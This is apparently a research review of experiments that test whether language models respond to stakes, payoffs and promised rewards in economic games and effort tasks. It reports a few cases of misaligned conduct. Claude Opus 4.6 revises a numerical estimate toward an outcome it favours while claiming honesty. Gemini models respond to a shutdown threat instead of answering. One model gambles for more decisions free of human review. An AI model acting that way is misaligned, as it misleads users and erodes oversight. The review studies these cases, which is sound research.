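Polachek and colleagues suggest that Gemini 1.5 Pro can take the value of the stakes into account. A simpler explanation is possible, because a proposer who always offers one rupee gives away a smaller share of every larger sum without considering the stakes, as the last row of the table shows. Gemini offered an average of about 1.2 rupees out of 20 and 2.6 out of 200, so most of the early decline in its share comes from offering close to the minimum. GPT-5.1 is more like the villagers in that the share it offered also fell over the four sums that they faced,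 although it stayed above 40 percent throughout.

Comparing the two games is a better test of strategy. A proposer who fears refusal has a reason to offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, and no proposer has a reason to offer less. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 offered more when the other player could refuse, except GPT-3.5 Turbo at the largest sum. The other five models generally offered less in the ultimatum game, which Polachek and colleagues interpret as a failure to distinguish the games.

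The instructions may partly explain this. The ultimatum version includes a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any offer, so the proposer keeps the most by offering the least. Kimi K1.5 seems to have taken this advice literally. It offered exactly one rupee out of 20 every time, and about one rupee out of 200. The dictator game instructions also recommend giving the minimum, but more briefly, and there Kimi gave away 25 percent of 20 rupees and 47 percent of 200. Neither a wish for money nor a fixed concern for the other player explains why Kimi gave less in the ultimatum game, where a low offer risks rejection.

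Repeating one instruction in the ultimatum prompt had a surprisingly large effect. Both versions of the prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and one version repeated this instruction near the end. The repetition raised Kimi's estimated offer by about 30 percentage points and Opus's by about 21. Raising the sum from 20 to 200,000 rupees had a smaller fitted effect, lowering the offer by about 6 points for Kimi and 9 for Opus. Sonnet 4.5 offered less with the repetition, giving exactly 30 percent in all 1,500 answers.

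Polachek and colleagues attribute the generous offers to training text that emphasizes fairness, and think many models lack a sense of how stakes should matter. The effect of the repeated sentence favors a somewhat different explanation, that the models are working out what kind of answer is expected. The prompt contains a promise of cash, a request for human behavior and a recommendation to make the smallest offer, and each model resolves the conflict differently.

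### Offers above one half

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used much simpler prompts. A typical one gives the model $10 to split with a person who can refuse the offer, and asks how much it proposes and why. The prompt doesn't tell the model to maximize anything or to imitate anyone. They tested six models, mostly small ones that run on an ordinary computer, with sums from $10 to $10,000, and drew 50 answers for each combination of model, sum and player types.

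The researchers expected two patterns. In "Spock mode", the model keeps nearly everything, as textbook theory predicts for selfish players. In "human mode", it offers a nearly equal split. They also found a third pattern, "altruistic mode", in which the model gives away well over half. The average share offered ranged from 7.5 percent for GPT-5 mini to 68 percent for the smaller of two Llama models from Meta, with Mistral 7B at 62 percent.

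Larger sums changed the models' offers in different directions here too. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the offer by about 5 points for Mistral and for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, by 9 for the larger Llama and by 13 for the smaller Llama. It raised the offer by about 6 points for Google's Gemma 3 and had no clear effect on GPT-5 mini's.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training for politeness produces the altruistic mode, but the models' written reasons often concern the risk of refusal. For example, one Mistral response recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to maximize the chance of getting anything. This would maximize the expected payoff only if the responder were very likely to reject less generous offers. An equal split earns $5 if accepted, so it is better than a certain $1 whenever the chance of acceptance is above one in five. When Mistral was the responder, the share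 it requested averaged 47 percent, so an equal split should usually have been enough.

Poor understanding of the game could explain these offers just as well as politeness could. In some of their written reasons, the models call the game zero-sum or claim that giving away most of the money is a Nash equilibrium. Researchers could separate fear of refusal from generosity by using the same prompts without the right to refuse. They could test the claim about politeness by comparing each model before and after post-training. Araujo and Uhlig did neither, and they caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer.

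A small offer doesn't necessarily maximize the proposer's payoff. Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much money each model's offers would earn, assuming that people refuse anything below 25 percent. When GPT-5 mini played for itself against a person, it lost about 60 percent of the maximum it could have earned, mainly because many of its offers were too low. The exact figure depends on the assumed threshold, but a proposer who wants to earn money when playing against real people has to predict what they will accept, and the textbook answer is a poor prediction of that.

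### Payoffs for someone else

In half of their prompts, Araujo and Uhlig changed the beneficiary by having a user ask for advice about the user's own money. The larger Llama's estimated offer to another AI system then dropped from 92 percent of the $10 to about 20 percent. The drop may reflect care with the user's money, but it may also come from the wording, because the request for advice introduces the game as "an economic problem", and that phrase alone might prompt a textbook answer. The same uncertainty applies to Llama 4 Scout, which was also far less generous as an adviser than as a player.

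When Gemma played for itself against another AI system, it offered about half of $10 and a much smaller share of larger sums. When it advised a person facing an AI system, it recommended offering almost nothing out of $10, but the recommended share rose steeply with the sum and reached well over half at $10,000. A simple tendency to protect the user doesn't explain these results.

DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026), in *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, studied a case where the decision affects a teammate. They used the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The hare always pays 8. The stag pays 9 if the other player also chooses it, and 1 otherwise. If the other player chooses the stag with probability q, the stag pays 1 + 8q on average, which is more than 8 only when q is above 7/8.

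OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 500 sessions of 15 rounds for itself and 500 for itself and a silent teammate who would receive the same points. Concern for the teammate shouldn't change which action is better, because the teammate gains and loses exactly when the player does. That concern acts like a larger k, making each mistake more serious. In the human experiment that DeAngelo and colleagues copied, responsibility made people more cautious: they chose the stag about 61 percent of the time for themselves and about 44 percent for the pair. GPT-4o-mini chose it 61 percent of the time for itself and 76 percent for the pair.

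The players quickly settled on one action and kept to it, so the 15,000 moves in each condition amount to little more than 500 independent observations. A difference of 15 points is still too large to be chance, but it is small compared with the effect of the names. When the options were renamed "Option A" and "Option B", the model chose the risky one only 1 percent of the time when playing for itself and 3 percent when playing for the pair. That 2-point difference could come from about three sessions out of 150, so it may be chance.

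Adding one sentence about gender to the prompt reversed the effect of responsibility. When the model was told it was a man, the share of stag choices fell from 79 percent when it chose for itself to 56 percent when it chose for the pair. When it was told it was a woman, the share fell from 63 to 18 percent. The payoffs were the same throughout. The model's match with people at 61 percent therefore looks like a coincidence of wording, and the study gives little reason to think that GPT-4o-mini has a stable attitude to risk, for itself or for others.

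### Equal splits under pressure

The dictator games of Cook and colleagues come closest to supporting a stable concern for others. They collected about 120 answers from each of ten openly available models, varying the wording and the sum. Most models gave away close to half in at least one version where they were the player, and the size of the sum made no meaningful difference. The two exceptions were Gemma 3, which always kept everything, and Llama 4 Maverick, which gave away only about 20 percent on average even in the version where it gave the most.

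To compare the models with people, Cook and colleagues estimated how much each one dislikes having more than the other player. For a dictator who gives away a share p of at most one half, their formula is

value = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p),

where α is the strength of that dislike. Giving away one more percentage point costs one point of money and reduces the inequality by two points. It is therefore worth doing if 2α is greater than 1. Above α = 1/2, the best choice is an equal split, and below it the best choice is to keep everything. The average for people in an earlier review was about 0.42. Most of the models came out well above that, between about 1.5 and 3.7. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception at about 0.17, and Gemma 3's constant answer didn't allow an estimate.

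A player with α = 1.5 and one with α = 3.7 have the same favorite division, so only the spread of their answers around one half can tell them apart. A model that writes "half" out of habit would have little spread and would get a high α, so the size of these estimates is less informative than it seems. Cook and colleagues see the indifference to the size of the sum as a sign of consistent preferences, but we would also expect it from a model with such a habit and no stake in the money.

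In another version, one player divides the money and the other picks a share. A selfish player should then divide it equally, and all eight reported models did so on average. The models can therefore give the right answer, but a habit of splitting equally would produce the same result.

Two further experiments aimed to move models away from the equal split. In the first, Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as other situations with the same payoffs. In one, a currency trader may offer a buyer a discount, but will receive the full market value if the buyer declines. Llama 4 Scout and Maverick offered no discount, and other models also moved toward keeping everything. The models' written reasoning suggests that the disguise works partly because they no longer connect the situation with research on dictator games. But the disguise also replaces a person sharing a pot with an institution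 buying currency, and even a fair-minded trader has no duty to give an institution a discount. The result shows that the models, like people, don't divide money equally in every situation.

In the second experiment, Cook and colleagues changed the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. They recorded activations for pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent". They then took the difference between the two sets and added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it played. This moved offers toward zero when added in the selfish direction and toward one half when added in the opposite direction. With extreme multiples, even Gemma 3 became more generous.

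This difference came from the currency prompts, but it also worked in the ordinary dictator game. The models therefore have some internal feature related to fairness that affects their offers in more than one setting. This is better evidence than the offers alone, because a habit tied to one familiar wording wouldn't carry over. It doesn't show that the models care about the recipient, because adding the difference may do much the same thing as adding "be fair" to the prompt.

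### Reasoning and the stated payoff

If departures from payoff-maximizing play are mistakes, models that reason better should make fewer of them. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas. This fits the prediction, but those models had been given selfish goals. Comparisons between models from different companies are also hard to interpret because the models differ in much more than reasoning.

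Cook and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison between Microsoft's Phi 4 and two variants of the same size with extra training in reasoning. The table gives the three models' estimated gifts in the dictator game.

| Wording | Phi 4 | Phi 4 Reasoning | Phi 4 Reasoning Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to the dictator | 52% | 30% | 35% |
| Dictator, addressed directly | 54% | 36% | 34% |
| Dictator, after a third-person description | 45% | 44% | 47% |

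With the first two wordings, the reasoning variants kept more of the money, though still less than a payoff maximizer would. With the third, the extra training made almost no difference. Asking a model to explain its answer, a weaker way to encourage reasoning, changed most models' gifts by only a few points.

Reasoning training didn't help in a task with a clear right answer. Cook and colleagues had the models play an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and must accept or reject permanent jobs. They told the models to maximize lifetime income, so accepting a wage below the benefit is a mistake. The reasoning variants of Phi 4 made this mistake more often than Phi 4 itself. Nobody else's income is at stake, so concern for others can't explain the mistake.

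DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, came closest to payoff-maximizing play in the dictator game of Polachek and colleagues, giving away almost nothing at any sum. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, but it often offered more. One of the two published reasoning traces mentions both the textbook answer and the usual human offers, and most of it is about which of them the user wants. It includes the thought that "maybe the experiment is testing whether participants follow the rational advice given", returns several times to the instruction to respond as a human, and ends with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20. More reasoning could have helped the model calculate the best offer, but could not establish whether the user wanted that offer or a typical human one.

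## Whether promised rewards make models perform better

A promised reward is a simpler test of a model's stake than a game. Someone who wants the reward should try harder, provided that trying harder would help to win it. To a model, the extra effort is worth

b × v × Δ,

where b is how likely the model thinks it is that the reward is real, v is what the reward is worth to it, and Δ is how much the extra effort raises its chance of winning. If any of the three is zero, the product is zero. So when a promise has no effect, the model may not believe it, may not care about the reward, or may already be doing the best it can.

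The idea that promised rewards make models perform better became popular in 2023. That year, Li and colleagues reported in a paper on a technique called EmotionPrompt that emotional appeals could improve a model's answers, and an example in which GPT-4 wrote a longer answer when offered a tip went viral. By early 2024, people had offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cash, concert tickets and world peace, and had threatened them with fines and death, but none of these promises or threats reliably produced better writing.

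### Tips and threats on exam questions

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. They asked 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, each 25 times per prompt. Besides a plain prompt, they tried eight variations. Two promised a tip for a correct answer, either $1,000 or a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or complain to HR, or included an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed.

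None of the variations reliably helped. On GPQA Diamond, 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the differences were small. On MMLU-Pro, 10 of 40 were significant, but these included sharp drops for two Gemini models, which responded to the shutdown email instead of answering the question. The one notable gain was almost 10 percentage points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro with a prompt that promised a billion dollars. That prompt also told the model that it was an expert, that its mother needed cancer treatment and that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, so the promised money may not have caused the gain.

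A trillion dollars is a billion times as much as $1,000, but nobody can pay it. If the probability of being paid falls by the same factor as the promised amount rises, a bigger promise is no better an incentive.

On individual questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, and Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions a prompt would help. Someone who tries offering a tip on one question could therefore conclude that tips raise accuracy, or that they lower it. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 answers has a standard error of 14 points, so a few differences of 30 points or more would be unsurprising among 198 questions.

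Exam questions may also be a poor test of effort. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026), a forum post about a later experiment, describes an attempt to raise scores on GPQA and on mathematics and programming benchmarks by telling models that the task was extremely important and that they should give their "absolute best effort". The scores did not improve. If a direct order to try harder makes no difference, then Δ is close to zero, and we should not expect money to make a difference either. The ceiling here is the best the model can do, which may be far below a perfect score.

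### Fifty cents per correct answer

Economists use real-effort tasks, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table, to measure how hard people work under different incentives. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether people in online experiments could hand these tasks to a language model, and whether promising the model money would change its accuracy. They gave eight tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and repeated each task 20 times with each of five prompts.

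| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 68.5% |
| No payment | 68.1% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no payment | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |

Each percentage comes from 3,680 answers, so an average gain of even 3 points from the promise is unlikely. The raw percentages are a better guide than the paper's regression tables, where some p-values are above 1, which is impossible. Belotti and colleagues found no sign that positive effects on some models cancelled out negative effects on others. For most combinations of model and task, scores with and without promised pay differed by at most two correct answers out of 20, and a model that did better with pay on one task often did worse on another.

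There wasn't much room for money to help. With plain instructions, average accuracy was already between 90 and 100 percent on four of the tasks. On three others it was between 25 and 37 percent, and Belotti and colleagues attribute the errors to weaknesses in counting, reading images and reasoning about several constraints. Camerer and Hogarth noted that payment also does little for people when a task is very easy or beyond their ability. But the best models got 75 to 85 percent on those three tasks, so the tasks were within some models' ability and still left them room to improve.

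All five prompts, including those that ruled out payment, told the model to solve each task "as accurately as possible". A model that follows this instruction is already trying to get every answer right, so the promise of fifty cents doesn't change its goal. The human persona made no difference either, although a faithful imitation of human participants would presumably include some who stop trying when they aren't paid.

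### Whether a model has effort to vary

Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that models "have no effort margin to adjust". In their view, each query sets off a fixed process that depends on the model's architecture, and mentioning money in the prompt doesn't change it, so the model is always making its maximum effort.

This is a reasonable description of how a model produces a single token, but not of how it produces an answer. Models that reason before answering can write a few lines or many pages, and the prompt affects when they stop. A model with a 2 percent chance of ending its reasoning after each step will take 50 steps on average. If a promised reward lowered that chance to 1 percent, the average would be 100 steps. Each step would take as much computation as before, so the total would double.

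The experiment was not designed to detect this. Belotti and colleagues set reasoning effort to "high" in the models that let them adjust it. They also limited the reasoning and the answer together to 2,048 tokens and counted anything longer as wrong, so a model that reasoned longer for the money could have scored lower by exceeding the limit. They recorded how many tokens the models used, but reported the totals only for the plain prompt. Comparing the totals for prompts with and without promised money would test their explanation more directly than comparing accuracy.

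Other experiments show that the prompt can change how much work a model does. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, added short statements before various tasks and measured the length and quality of the responses. Telling a model that the task was meaningless, or too difficult to be worth the effort, made its responses shorter and worse. Threatening it with the loss of money made its responses longer. A promise of $1,000 had mixed effects on performance, and in four of the five models it had a smaller effect than the threatened loss.

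These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which don't produce separate reasoning before they answer. The experiment therefore measured the length of the answers, and a longer answer may contain more padding instead of more thought. The discouraging prompts are also close to instructions. One included the phrase "no point in trying hard", and a model that then writes less may just be following it. Even so, a model that always tried its hardest would not have responded this way.

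Persistence is another way to measure effort. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models to send a small sum in Bitcoin to a named recipient, such as an animal charity or a political party. The payment tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times each model tried before giving up, excluding cases where it refused to pay. Separately, they asked each model to rate how much it would like each recipient to get a donation.

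The models tended to make more attempts for recipients they had rated highly. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients per model, correlations around 0.5 or below could be due to chance, so the evidence is strongest for Claude. Claude and Gemini made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient themselves. In that condition, Gemini was still trying in 68 percent of runs when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns.

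Betley and colleagues call this experiment exploratory, and how much a model likes the recipient is only one possible explanation for the result. A model may also treat a payment to a political party as more sensitive and return to the user sooner for confirmation. But the architecture clearly didn't fix the number of attempts, because the same model stopped sooner for some recipients than for others.

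### Prizes that the models had ranked

If models can vary their effort, the next step is to offer them something they seem to want. Money is a doubtful choice, since a model has no obvious use for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, what they preferred. Their paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gives the full account of the experiment in the forum post.

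The models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving one cockroach. Other outcomes involved people of different religions or countries, or the adoption of a political policy. Zhou and Ackerman used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, with a noisy-choice rule similar to the logit rule. The estimates correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of the choices set aside for checking, which shows that each model ranked the outcomes consistently.

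The prompt then described a competition in which a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes as a prize if the model's work was the best. The prize came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. The models wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. A panel of three other language models then compared the two pieces of work without seeing the prizes.

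Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected the quality of the work. They urged the model to take the greatest possible care, called it "world-class" instead of "skilled", or offered it a harmful prize, such as funding for bioweapons research. The table shows how often the panel preferred the first version in each pair, excluding ties. The last column shows how many of 59 text features, such as length, vocabulary and depth of argument, changed in the direction the panel tended to favor.

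| Comparison | First version won | Features that changed in the favored direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exhortation or none | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 66.1% |
| High-ranked or low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% | 40.7% |

The exhortation clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the "world-class" role in 10, and a high-ranked prize in none. The prize's overall win rate of 51.2 percent (95 percent interval, 48.7 to 53.6) is consistent with chance. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help, and neither did the prizes in additional tests on programming and mathematics.

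If the prizes were simply too similar in value to matter, a bigger difference in utility should have had a bigger effect, but the slope of the win rate against the utility gap was only 0.0040, with an interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203. When Zhou and Ackerman compared prizes of different utility with no stated prize, the slope was 0.0047, with an interval from −0.0060 to 0.0154. A separate regression puts the rise in the win rate at 0.7 percentage points per unit of utility, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. The gaps range from about 0.3 to 4.2 units, so at the upper end of that interval the win rate would rise by about 12 points from the smallest gap to the largest. The experiment makes a strong effect of the prizes unlikely, but it can't exclude a weak one.

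The models could have written better essays when promised a high-ranked prize. Those essays were no better than ones written with the exhortation's baseline prompt, and the exhortation easily improved on that baseline, so a ceiling on quality doesn't explain the result.

The exhortation doesn't prove that models respond to incentives, though, because it describes the work the user wants. When told not to produce a "merely adequate" essay, the model writes a longer text with rarer words. The harmful prizes are a closer comparison because they appear in the same sentence as the other prizes, and the prompt doesn't mention quality. They lowered the quality of the work even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. A prize can therefore affect how well a model writes, at least when the model has been trained to avoid helping with it.

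The forum post mentions a small exception to the main result. Where the utility gap was largest, writing done for the high-ranked prize won 57.3 percent of the time, entirely because of the political policies. The models seem to have written worse when the prize was a policy they had ranked very low, just as they did for the harmful prizes. They were therefore responding to their own rankings, but only for low-ranked policies, since a policy they ranked highly produced no better work than an unspecified prize.

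### Disbelief, people and motivation

A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the prizes were fictional. A model that doesn't believe the prize is real has no reason to write a better essay for it, even if it cares about pandas. The researchers replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same prompts and did change the models' work. They also had two other models read the original models' written reasoning, and these found signs of belief much more often than signs of suspicion.

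Neither reply is conclusive. Safety training may teach a model to hold back whenever a request mentions bioweapons, whether or not it believes the story, because a mistake could do so much harm. It would then respond to a fictional bioweapon but not to a fictional panda. The model's written reasoning is also limited evidence, because the main experiment ran with reasoning turned off, and a model can doubt the sponsor without writing about it.

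Another result in *Value Leakage* makes it harder to attribute everything to disbelief. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates toward the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then repeatedly revised the figure until it reached 36 million, under the 40 million threshold, while insisting that it was being honest.

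This donation is hardly more believable than the sponsor's promise about pandas, yet it changed the answers. One difference is in Δ. The model is given the threshold for the donation, so it can secure the donation by moving its estimate across. In the essay competition, it has no information about the other entrants or how much a better argument would help. It may also be easier to change a number than to write a better essay. Most of these models weren't in the competition, so the comparison only suggests why one promise worked and the other didn't.

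Another commenter asked how people would behave in the same competition. The researchers agreed that a human comparison would be useful, but said it was beyond their budget and that their point stood without one. However, their argument that the models' preferences are unlike human desires relies on the claim that human desires motivate effort. Camerer and Hogarth found that payment often fails to improve people's average performance, and people who would rather save a panda than a cockroach might not write a better essay about bicycle lanes to save the panda. Without human participants, we don't know how large an effect a real desire would have had.

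A third commenter pointed to a study by Nahum and colleagues as evidence that models do have preferences that drive their behavior. The researchers asked models to rate their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks and tended to pick the ones they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with the quality of the models' work, with an average correlation between 0.33 and 0.41 depending on how the researchers asked about motivation. Promising $1,000 for a task raised its rating and made the models more likely to choose it.

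The reply in the thread was that the two experiments measure different things. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the prize, while Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks. A model's rating of its motivation to do a task may in effect be a prediction of how well it will do. The ratings and their explanations support this. Models gave low ratings to tasks they would do badly regardless of motivation, such as counting to a billion, and the explanation for a low rating was often that the task was illegal or that the model wasn't capable of it.

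Choosing the task with the $1,000, like choosing $5 over $3, doesn't show that a model wants the money. The researchers stopped each model after it had chosen, before it did any work, so it gave up nothing by choosing that task. When the models did carry out tasks for $1,000, the promised money had inconsistent effects on the quality of their work.

According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division. The models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

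### What a failed promise leaves open

A promised reward will have no effect if the model is already performing as well as it can, doesn't believe the promise, or is indifferent to the reward. These explanations predict different responses to other prompts, so researchers can tell them apart by changing more than the size of the reward.

| Reason for no effect | Factor near zero | Exhortation to try harder | A reward that the model believes in |
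|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Δ | No effect | No effect |
| Disbelief | b | Better work | Better work |
| Indifference | v | Better work | No effect |

The ceiling is enough to explain the exam results if the models Meincke and colleagues tested were like the later ones that didn't improve when told to try harder. We can't tell whether it also explains the results on the real-effort tasks, because none of Belotti and colleagues' prompts asked for more effort than the others. The writing competition rules out the ceiling, but the models may still have disbelieved the offer or been indifferent to the prize. A model that disbelieved the offer might work for the same prize if it had good reason to expect that someone would pay, whereas an indifferent model has no stake in the prize.

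Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences they measured "do not serve as behavioral incentives". Their data support that conclusion for promises of this kind, which is a good reason not to predict a model's effort from its ranking of outcomes. The forum post goes further and proposes assuming that these models lack desires until there is evidence otherwise. That proposal assumes that the models probably believed the promises, which researchers could test with a more convincing promise. They could fund the prize, give the model a way to verify the payment, and compare its work with what it produces when the sponsor is invented.

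## Attempts to give models something at stake

A few researchers have tried to make promised rewards more convincing by delivering them. But a consequence works as a stake only if it happens, the model takes it to be real, and the model would choose differently if the consequence changed. Economists who pay people usually meet all three conditions, because participants receive the money, expect it and want it.

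With models, each condition can hold without the others. The formula for promised rewards included belief and value, as b and v, but not delivery, because people will work for a promise they believe even if nobody keeps it. Belief doesn't always match delivery in people either. Brañas-Garza and colleagues told some participants that payments were hypothetical, and most of them still thought they might get the money.

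| Attempt | Does the consequence happen? | Does the model take it to be real? | Do its choices respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise tips or prizes for good work | Usually not | Unknown | Not reliably |
| Say that tokens will buy computing power or money | No | Unknown | Slightly, in most models |
| Offer compensation for objecting, and pay it | Yes | Unknown | No clear response to the money |
| Give an agent $5 to spend | Yes | Some agents suspected fraud | Not tested |
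| Use a game's payoffs as training rewards | The model changes | Belief isn't needed | Later choices change |

Delivering a payoff cannot by itself affect a model's answer. The model's answer probabilities depend on the text it receives, so they are the same for two identical prompts even if the experimenter pays after only one of them. Delivery can affect an answer only through something the model can observe before it chooses, such as a balance it can check, or through training that changes the model.

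### Tokens that are said to buy something

A described consequence is one that the prompt says will follow but that the experimenters don't carry out. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization Rethink Priorities, tested whether described consequences affect how nine models gamble. The study didn't try to convince the models that anyone would deliver the payoffs, so it doesn't show whether they believed anyone would.

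The basic gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, with equal chances, so it is worth 10 tokens on average. The alternative is a sure amount. The researchers vary this amount in steps of one token and show the model only one amount at a time. The model should prefer the gamble when the sure amount is low and switch to the sure amount as it rises.

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the model would pick each option half the time. The researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's choices along the ladder. If a model gambles when the sure amount is 7 tokens but takes the sure amount when it is 8, its certainty equivalent is about 7.5, which makes it risk-averse. A model that maximizes expected tokens gambles when the sure amount is 9 and has no reason to prefer either option at 10. If it takes the sure amount at 10, its estimated certainty equivalent is 9.5.

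At first the tokens had no use, and only the beneficiary varied between prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.50 whether it chose for itself, a person or another AI system. Claude Opus 5 scored 9.10 for itself, 7.98 for a person and 9.48 for another AI, and Kimi K3 scored 9.60, 7.76 and 9.18. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on the beneficiary, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. The models were asked to estimate what the person would prefer, so their caution may reflect a prediction that the person would be risk-averse, as people tend to be.

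The researchers then added a short explanation of what the final number of tokens would determine. For the model or another AI, the tokens determined either how many extra GPU cores (processors) it would get to help with future tasks or how strongly its future responses would be steered toward being helpful and aligned. For a person, each token was worth $10. The table shows how far each explanation moved the certainty equivalent, in tokens. A minus sign means more caution, and an asterisk marks a shift that was still statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

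| Model | Self, GPU cores | Self, steering | Other AI, GPU cores | Other AI, steering | Person, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.51* | −1.06* | −0.89* | −1.18* | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.22* | −0.31* | −0.25* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | unusable | unusable | unusable | −0.10* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.06 | −0.32* | −0.08 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
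| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.67* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.10 | −0.45* | +0.14* | −0.26* | −0.35* |
| Kimi K3 | −0.29* | −0.73* | −0.28 | −0.59* | +0.39* |
| GLM-5.2 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.27* | −0.24* | +0.02 |

Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence. Of the 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed significant shifts, 18 of them toward caution. One possible interpretation is that the models treated the tokens as worth something, since people also tend to become more cautious when the stakes are real.

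The shifts were small, however. Only two, both for Opus 5 with steering, were larger than one step of the ladder. Qwen counts as a responding model because of a shift of a tenth of a token, with a 95 percent interval that includes zero.

Opus 5's results also vary with changes that shouldn't matter. In a separate test with the same gamble, the researchers reworded the prompt in 37 ways and, in another series, added one of 31 sentences to it. Some of these sentences were about the value of the tokens, but others were about unrelated things, such as the day being Tuesday or how rocks form. Even without the most extreme fifth of the results, Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by 0.86 tokens across the rewordings and by 0.91 across the added sentences, which is about as much as most of its shifts in the table.

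The paper's figures show that Opus 5 was the least stable model in this test, although its text calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others. The figures measure variability, and Opus 5 has the highest number in every column. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 didn't vary at all across the same rewordings and sentences, apart from the fifth that the researchers had set aside. Those sentences included claims that the tokens were hypothetical, that they were real, and that they would convert to compute credits.

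Another comparison in the paper makes the effect on Opus 5 look weaker. The researchers estimated how each model handles gambles over dollars with no beneficiary or consequence, then compared its other choices with that baseline. All eight of Opus 5's token results were within 0.04 of the baseline on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of at most about 0.8 tokens. By this measure, neither the beneficiary nor the consequence had a noticeable effect. A useful further control would be an explanation of similar length that ties the tokens to something worthless, such as the color of a chart.

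### What a certainty equivalent can reveal

Even a large and reliable shift wouldn't show that a model wants GPU cores. Suppose a model values n cores at √n. The gamble is then worth half of √20, or about 2.24, the same as 5 cores for certain, so its certainty equivalent is 5. If the model cared a thousand times as much about cores, both values would be a thousand times as large and the certainty equivalent would still be 5. If each extra core were instead worth as much as the last, the certainty equivalent would be 10, however much the model cared.

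The measure therefore depends on how quickly the value of each additional core falls, not on how valuable cores are. GPT-5.6 Sol's constant 9.50 is compatible with either a strong desire for cores or no interest in them. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate attitudes to risk from the diminishing value of the goods. Under the logit rule, a larger stake would make the switch from the gamble to the sure amount more abrupt, but most of the newer models already switch abruptly when the tokens have no use.

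A model also may or may not want more of what the prompt offers. In one of 13 more realistic scenarios, an AI system chooses between two sets of rules for how many decisions it may make without human review. One version offers a guaranteed 14 decisions out of 100, or an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the guaranteed 14, writing that it doesn't value independent decision-making for its own sake and that human oversight catches errors it might miss. In another version, with a guaranteed 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble would average 45 unreviewed decisions and took it.

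A model's explanation may not be the real reason for its choice, but Opus 5's answer would make sense for a system that would rather not have more autonomy. Rewarding such a system with autonomy would actually penalize it. Smith's condition of nonsatiation, that people always prefer more of the reward, is a safe assumption when paying people money, but not when offering a model autonomy, steering or perhaps even computing power.

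### Newer models act on expected value

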